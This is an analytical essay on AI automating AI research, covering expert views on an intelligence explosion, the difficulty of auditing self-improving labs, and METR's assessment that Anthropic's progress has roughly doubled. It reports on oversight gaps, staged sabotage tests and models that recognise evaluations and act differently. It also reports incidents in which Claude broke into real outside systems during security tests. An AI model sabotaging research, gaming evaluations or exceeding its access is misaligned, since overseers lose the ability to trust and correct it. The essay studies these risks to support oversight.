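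Secrecy of this kind is plausible. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected internal use usually cited competitive advantage and scarce compute. But pressure to earn money gives companies a reason to release models, and ideas leak when staff change jobs. If leading models stay only months apart, similar rates of acceleration across companies may prevent any group from gaining a decisive lead.

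### Who holds the view, and how strongly

The interview study by Field and colleagues, published in March 2026, gives the most detailed account of what AI researchers think. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 11 worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews people said it amplifies other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than society could understand or regulate it. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, although the study's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

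Those counts probably overstate the level of concern among AI researchers as a whole. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants were found through personal contacts or recommendations, some of which were made in a training programme for alignment researchers. One person devised the categories. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth. Someone can also call a risk severe and urgent and still think extinction is very unlikely.

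In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned over the race to build self-improving AI, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). He is concerned about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, and he sees no solution yet to the problem of aligning it (钛媒体, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief). In 2025 he had already called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he was still very worried about later ones (evhub, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

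In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that the public will mistake the 10% figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measurement. It still shows that Hubinger, who is responsible for solving the problem, doesn't consider failure a remote possibility.

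In their paper, Yoshua Bengio, Chan and colleagues call the severe outcomes uncertain but urge governments to prepare now. Bengio went further in an October 2026 essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument's usual assumption that growth will keep accelerating. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he contends that this claim needs very strong evidence and doesn't have it. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and ideas that get harder to find. For example, keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

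Thorstad's less familiar objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. Computing power has risen exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly. Exponential improvement in AI software might likewise produce only linear growth in ability.

Even if each doubling of software efficiency adds the same amount of ability, ability can still grow explosively if the doublings come faster and faster. In the growth model with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the first ten doublings take 5.8 units of time and the next ten take 1.4, so ability rises about four times as fast during the second ten. The objection therefore depends on whether r is above 1. The central estimates weigh somewhat against Thorstad, but they are very uncertain.

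The argument for danger also doesn't require a singularity, only that AI progress faster than people can correct problems. A few years of progress at several times the old pace might be enough. Thorstad's case is a stronger objection to the claim that AI could overpower human control, because self-improvement that slowed early might never produce a system capable of that.

### Whether safety work and society could keep up

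If AI speeds up all research, it should speed up safety research too, and the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it might not widen. Much planning at AI companies depends on this hope. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a path to safe advanced AI that relies heavily on AI doing alignment research.

There is some evidence that AI can help with safety research. Anthropic's agents beat experienced researchers at reducing measurable faults, and Chen and colleagues found that the agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they warn that automated research is riskier on problems that are hard to supervise, where a person may fail to notice the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Success is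 easier to measure in capability research, so equal access to AI labour may not produce equal progress in the two fields. A company would also need some reason to trust the AI doing the safety work, since that AI might have the flaw it was supposed to find.

Others expect change to be gradual enough for people to adapt. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement is often treated as all or nothing, when it looks "much more gradual". Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in narrow areas, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society a warning. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could also slow the effects on the physical world.

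This is a good reply to any scenario in which superintelligence appears overnight with no earlier signs. The Hugging Face break-in was an early sign, and it came while agents were still weak enough for people to contain the damage. But gradual progress helps only if people use the time to correct the problems they find. Slow adoption elsewhere also gives little protection against a self-improvement loop inside a company, running on models the public hasn't seen.

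### The weakest premise

The premise about goals has the weakest evidence so far. AI already does most of the work in parts of the leading companies, and a doubled pace of development makes it credible that AI could advance faster than people can correct problems. Today's systems provide little direct evidence that AI could overpower human control, but this becomes plausible if self-improvement produces AI far better than people at strategy, persuasion and hacking. Competition makes it plausible that nobody would stop developing AI, though companies have paused before.

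The premise about goals holds only if a serious flaw exists, survives repeated attempts to remove it and still matters in a much more capable system. *Subliminal Learning* shows that traits can spread between models despite filtering, and current agents do misbehave. But *Teaching Claude Why* shows that training can greatly reduce bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. No published experiment has followed a flaw in a frontier model's goals through several generations of largely automated development.

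This is more a gap in the evidence than a reason for reassurance. The successes in alignment involve models that people had months to study, and fast self-improvement would remove that time. Progress on alignment would also do little to prevent the concentration of power, because a group that wants to dominate others would find reliably obedient AI more useful than AI with its own goals.

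## The view that outsiders could not audit the process

Many people doubt that an audit, meaning a check by people other than the developer, would be possible if AI were improving itself. Someone has to find a flaw in a model before anyone can correct it, and the people best placed to look work for the company that made the model. An automated laboratory might produce far more work than anyone could read, and the company would decide who got to see it. Some also say that mathematics rules out a reliable check.

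An auditor might want to know how fast a company's models are improving, what a particular AI-made change does, or whether the finished model is safe. An auditor who can answer one of these questions may not be able to answer the others. A company could measure its pace accurately even if nobody there understood the code. An auditor could understand every line of a training program without knowing how the trained model would behave, because that depends on the weights.

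### Why each check gets harder

Auditors usually measure speed by giving successive models the same tasks. This works until a model completes nearly all of them. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. With a little extra evidence from Anthropic, it judged the model to be roughly on trend. For its September assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten working days of access for them.

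Harder tasks would help, but they take a lot of expert time. Comparing a model with people on 20 tasks that each take an expert a month, with three experts per task, would require five person-years of expert work. The models would keep improving in the meantime.

Individual changes get harder to check because they no longer have a human author who can explain them. Someone still approves each change but can do so without understanding it, and there are many more changes to approve.

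Checking the safety of the finished model gets harder as AI takes over more of the training, because flaws can enter at more points and fewer people understand those points well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can also recognise many tests and behave differently in them, so good results may not carry over to real use.

### Eight hundred changes a day

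Suppose a laboratory produces 100 changes a day and its reviewers can read all of them. If one change in 1,000 contains a hidden serious fault, such a fault appears about once every ten days, and a reviewer has a chance to catch it. AI then raises output to 800 changes a day, but the reviewers can still read only 100, or 12.5%. The 700 unread changes contain 0.7 serious faults on an average day, or about 255 a year.

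Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave 0.6 faults a day unread. If the existing reviewers could instead pick out the riskiest 100 changes, and those contained half of the faults, 0.4 a day would go unread. If AI reviewers read the 700 changes that people skip and caught nine in ten of the faults in them, 0.07 a day would get through, or about one every two weeks.

That last figure is based on the assumption that the AI reviewer spots the AI author's mistakes as well as it spots anyone else's. A model that does both jobs may overlook the mistakes it tends to make, and it would not report itself if it were hiding something. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on intelligence explosions, call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge.

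There is some evidence that people are already reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. It compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period up to June 2026. By then the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their former level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use.

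Accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools received the least scrutiny. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024. That share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout.

Fewer comments per line could also mean better code or longer changes, and open-source projects differ from frontier companies. Still, someone who counted only approvals on ordinary changes would have seen almost no difference. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

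In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed a rule that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A person who approves 800 changes a day without reading them would arguably comply with this rule. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

### When a company searches its own records

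Volume is also a problem for records of what AI agents have done. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

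Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 75 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

AI searched on a scale that people could not have attempted, which is a point in favour of auditing. The result also depended on Claude's judgement of Claude's behaviour. The company found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which suggests that preparing for an audit can uncover problems before the auditor reads anything.

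### Questioning the people instead of reading the code

Auditors who can't read all of a company's research can still examine a sample of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which outside experts pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff would get little notice and would have to answer without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody could.

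If a share f of projects would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A company that had broadly lost track of its own research could therefore expect an auditor to notice within a few months.

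Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, an auditor would have to read about 4,600 randomly chosen changes for a 99% chance of finding at least one. That would take the reviewers in the earlier example 46 days, during which the laboratory would produce nearly 37,000 changes.

No frontier company has tried comprehension audits, and the grading rules are untested. The audits would check whether staff understand the changes they approve, but wouldn't determine whether the resulting model is safe. The proposal doesn't require staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can.

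### What Rice, Gödel and Löb rule out

Some doubts about auditing come from mathematical logic, and they would apply even to an auditor with unlimited staff and complete access.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. The result applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack.

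To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program that can't delete files, and add a final instruction that deletes one. The new program deletes a file only if the original program finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

Rice's theorem implies that nobody can build a scanner that correctly judges the safety of every program, but it gives no reason to expect any particular audit to fail. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program never deletes a file. Auditors can refuse any program they can't prove anything about, and a company could require its AI to write code in a style that makes proofs easier. Programmers also use checkers every day that sometimes return "don't know".

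In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving design called the Gödel machine. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its environment and a goal. It searches for a proof that a specific rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further, and it makes the change only if it finds one. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

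Every change to a Gödel machine would come with a proof, so an auditor could check it without following the machine's reasoning. The design therefore shows that strict checking and recursive self-improvement are compatible in principle, though the proofs would be only as reliable as the description of the environment they rely on. In practice, developers find nearly all improvements to AI by experiment. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new order for the training text will produce a better model, so a Gödel machine would never adopt it, even if it worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proofs with tests, which is why it can make progress.

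*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a further difficulty. It concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. The AI is trying to build a successor that follows the same policy and also uses T.

1. Before building the successor, the AI must prove in T that the successor's actions will be safe.
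2. It knows that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
3. It therefore needs to show, within T, that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks this step. For any statement, T can prove "if T proves this, it is true" only when T can already prove the statement itself.

The AI can't guarantee in advance that proofs it hasn't seen are sound. It could give that guarantee for a successor that used a weaker formal system, but then each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds but considered them only a partial answer.

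An outside auditor has easier options. One is to accept T as sound on other grounds, as mathematicians do with their usual axioms. Another is to have the successor present each proof before it acts, so that nobody has to trust its reasoning in general. Companies today approve new models using tests rather than proofs. The obstacle matters most to someone who wants certainty to carry through many generations of AI without outside checks.

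### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

The best reply to the argument from volume is that checking a proof is much easier than finding or understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further computer checks by an outside mathematician confirmed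 the result.

At ten seconds a line, a mathematician would have needed more than 23 working years to read the proof. But Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, using a small program called the kernel that tests each step against fixed rules. People have to check that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Once they have, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the kernel would check one by an AI far beyond human understanding in the same way.

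The method also works for software. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, but AI can now write far longer proofs. An AI company could require proofs for many of its changes, for example that a faster routine gives the same results as the one it replaces, or that a program handling private data never sends any of it elsewhere.

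But the claim that a training change is safe has no exact statement to prove, whereas the Riemann hypothesis can be written in one line. To make the claim exact, somebody would have to define harm, describe the world in which the model will act, and specify how the change will alter its weights. Even a narrow requirement, such as never helping anyone build a weapon, depends on what counts as help. An auditor could substitute an exact claim, such as that the model refuses 10,000 particular requests, but running those requests would establish this without a proof, and would not show how the model responds to any others. The behaviour that matters is not specified in code that a person wrote, and so far nobody can read it from the weights.

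Suppose half of the example laboratory's 800 daily changes could come with proofs that they contain no serious fault, and reviewers read 100 of the remaining 400. If the faults had been spread evenly across all 800, 0.3 faults a day would go unreviewed instead of 0.7. But changes to training data and scoring are both the hardest to prove anything about and the most likely to affect a model's goals. If all the faults were in the half without proofs, 0.6 a day would still go unreviewed.

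People would also have to read the specifications, because a valid proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. If AI wrote 400 specifications a day too, part of the original problem would return.

Machine-checked proof is therefore a strong answer to this view for ordinary code and for the software that confines AI agents. It can make a laboratory much easier to audit, but it does not show that the laboratory's models are safe.

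### What companies let outsiders see

None of these methods helps an auditor who doesn't know that a model exists. Some models that companies use for research are not public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal system identified only as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Chan and colleagues write that reporting rules mostly don't cover this kind of internal research use, or don't specify what companies must report.

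METR's October review of the same report shows how much outside reviewers depend on the access a company gives them. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions at its request.

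Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

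Relying on a model's inability to do much harm is worrying if AI is improving itself, because the model's successor may be able to do more. Audits that reached the same verdict every few months would depend on the models' limited capabilities, which the company was working hard to increase.

Greater access can change what auditors conclude. METR later saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

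But the public can't see everything an auditor sees. When METR studied acceleration at Anthropic, it could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and arguably matters more when the secret is a way to accelerate AI. Still, the public has to trust METR's judgement on evidence it can't see, much as METR has to trust Anthropic to show it everything relevant.

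Auditors would be easier to trust if they didn't depend on the companies' goodwill. METR received no payment for its summary on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it. Even an unpaid auditor may hesitate to offend a company that can refuse access next time. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be compulsory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

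Companies have cooperated more than the pessimistic view would predict. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require auditors to work inside some AI companies, and compare this with the American nuclear regulator. An embedded auditor could learn about unreleased models as staff do. This would remove much of the secrecy problem at any company that kept its word.

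### Experts who read the same data differently

Even with good access, outsiders might not be able to settle what the evidence means. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop for people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views formed two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier.

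The participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI multiplies productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, and overcomes each obstacle on the way. In another, it automates more and more of the work but still runs out of improvements to make. In a third, tasks that AI can't do hold everything else back. In a fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so research speeds up but still needs them.

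Toner and colleagues found that both sceptics and people who expected rapid progress could explain away contrary evidence. At the time, AI was poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. When AI automated more research tasks, those who expected rapid progress saw a feedback loop getting stronger, while sceptics saw AI finishing the easy tasks before progress stalled. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

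This view seems right about the eventual outcome but too pessimistic about measurement. Evidence of faster progress has since changed several forecasters' minds about how soon full automation will come, though they still disagree about what would happen afterwards. An auditor can be useful without predicting where the process will end. For example, people who disagree about whether a company's rate of progress will double again can still benefit from knowing that it has already doubled.

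The workshop also raised a problem of timing. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering and experiments up to having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that signs of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. Newer tests such as *TASTE* now cover small parts of this work.

Despite their differences, the participants broadly agreed that explosive scenarios were possible and that better indicators were worth collecting. The report marks three as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of improvement in training methods, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. Genewein and colleagues likewise call tracking such indicators a modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits.

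### What an auditor could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics in response to the general call for indicators. It focuses on what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In the laboratory with 800 changes, the need for oversight rises with output, but people still read only 100 changes. The need also rises if AI makes more mistakes than people do, or if each decision has larger consequences.

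Six of the metrics show what an auditor could learn, and where each would fall short.

| What the auditor wants to know | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | May require new tests and training runs |
| How fast AI is improving | AI's scores on research tasks | Models soon reach the top, and tasks can leak into training data |
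| What AI-made changes do | Share of AI's work with defects, by how closely people checked it | Misses defects that nobody has found yet |
| What AI-made changes do | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Doesn't show whether a model would try sabotage unprompted |
| Whether the model is safe | Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | Tests are simpler than real research |
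| Whether the model is safe | Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Counts only the attempts that somebody notices |

The staged sabotage test is probably the most informative for the effort it takes. The company tells an AI to sabotage research in an isolated copy of the AI's working environment, then counts how often the company's normal oversight detects the sabotage. This checks the oversight system without requiring anyone to understand the model. The test would be hard to set up well because the copy has to resemble the real laboratory closely.

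The metrics are more useful together than separately. If AI were making more of the high-stakes decisions and its work also contained more defects, an auditor would have good reason for alarm, though either change alone might be harmless. Bodkin and colleagues object that no one has said what value of any metric should make a company stop. They also point out that the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automation don't measure whether staff understand the work.

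Automated research could also be easier to audit than human research. Agents leave detailed logs, whereas much of a human researcher's work leaves no record. A company can also monitor its agents continuously, which employees would be unlikely to accept for themselves. AI could give researchers more time for checking and better tools for it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare this with the move from low-level to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended.

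These advantages help only if a company chooses to use them. Researchers who save time by delegating their coding may spend that time making the next model more capable, which would create more work to check.

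## How much AI is already speeding up AI development

The most thorough outside check on the pace of AI research so far took place at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied how fast the company's models were improving and why. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The other evidence, from code counts, surveys and trials, is weaker. Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up.

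### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news report on the assessment, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them.

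The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees gained access. The results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz argues that the results for internal models rule this out. Including the latest internal models also slightly raised the estimated acceleration.

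| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings nearly two years' worth of earlier progress. The 95% interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing the assumptions about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to what can be concluded from the benchmarks.

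Figures that Anthropic published in April 2026 show how much such estimates can depend on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth on the index rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second calculation had only a couple of months of data after the change, and one very strong model dominated that data. METR had several more months of data and more models.

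METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speedup look too large. For example, if the index now rises 28 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15 but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 20. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so including them would distort the comparison. METR also notes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly for a period before late 2025.

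METR based its judgement of "about twice" on more than the index, including evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. A year at 1.3 times the old rate would bring less than four months of extra progress, while a year at 3 times would bring two extra years.

The finding also applies only to tasks with a clear specification and a gradable result. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Success on such tasks can overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which about half of the AI-written software fixes that passed a benchmark's tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models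 already get nearly everything right), so they are less informative about the newest models than about older ones.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, then without AI's help they would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it to credit to AI.

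AI could have this effect by making more experiments practical. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. So far, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the parts of training that matter most, although staff had seen early signs that this might soon change.

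Growth in compute could also explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. But companies use a great deal of compute to test ideas too, and Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration depends on growth in this research compute. METR's finding covers only training compute, so it doesn't refute that argument.

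People may also deserve more of the credit. Another researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The Hacker News user andsoitis posted a passage, apparently from the document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April, attributing the model's jump to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the AI then available. Human inventions have sped up progress before. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration, visible in three of the four measures it examined, coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

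In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. This fits METR's finding about training compute, although it comes from the company that METR was studying. It does not show whether people or AI found the better methods. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with Tadepalli's explanation.

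If methods contribute most of the progress, a doubled pace requires less help from AI than it would otherwise. With training compute growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace means that methods must improve faster by a factor of

2 + log(yearly gain from compute) / log(yearly gain from methods)

Genewein and colleagues put the annual gains at 3.75-fold from compute and threefold from methods, so methods would have to improve 3.2 times as fast. If compute instead contributed a twofold gain and methods a sixfold one, methods would have to improve only 2.4 times as fast. Under Cotra's rule that progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, the researcher uplift needed would fall from about tenfold to just under sixfold.

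The index can show that progress became faster but not why, so AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions. It lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration.

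Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the heavy redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help rivals speed up.

Readers can test released models, compare Anthropic's results with the public version of the index, and judge whether METR's published analysis supports a range of 1.1 to 2.9. They can't test the internal models or inspect Anthropic's training records. They also can't follow the reasoning from the hidden evidence to the 80% figure, so they have only METR's judgement for that figure. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

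METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it, so full publication would not have settled everything.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. That statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the company's estimate was to a doubling. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2x was plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

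METR disclosed reasons to be cautious about its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

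However, Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Before METR's assessment, the best-known evidence was Anthropic's report in *When AI builds itself* that code merged per engineer had risen eightfold. Anthropic warned that this figure overstates the gain in productivity. It also reported that human review had become a bottleneck, so some of the time saved in writing code was lost waiting for review.

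Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much AI speeds up coding, or how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and discussion. Kwa points out that the amount of code produced limits the possible combinations of these two quantities.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Let g be how many times faster AI makes coding, σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, U the researcher uplift and M the rise in code output. If researchers divide their time as well as they can, then

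U = (½g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 gives these results. At σ = 1 the formulas reduce to U = √M.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up in coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, code is of little use without other work, so researchers spend most of the time they save on something else. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. In the bottom row, code can replace most other work, so researchers code nearly all day and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is close to 3 in both rows. Kwa points out that this is partly luck, because the result is least sensitive to σ when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

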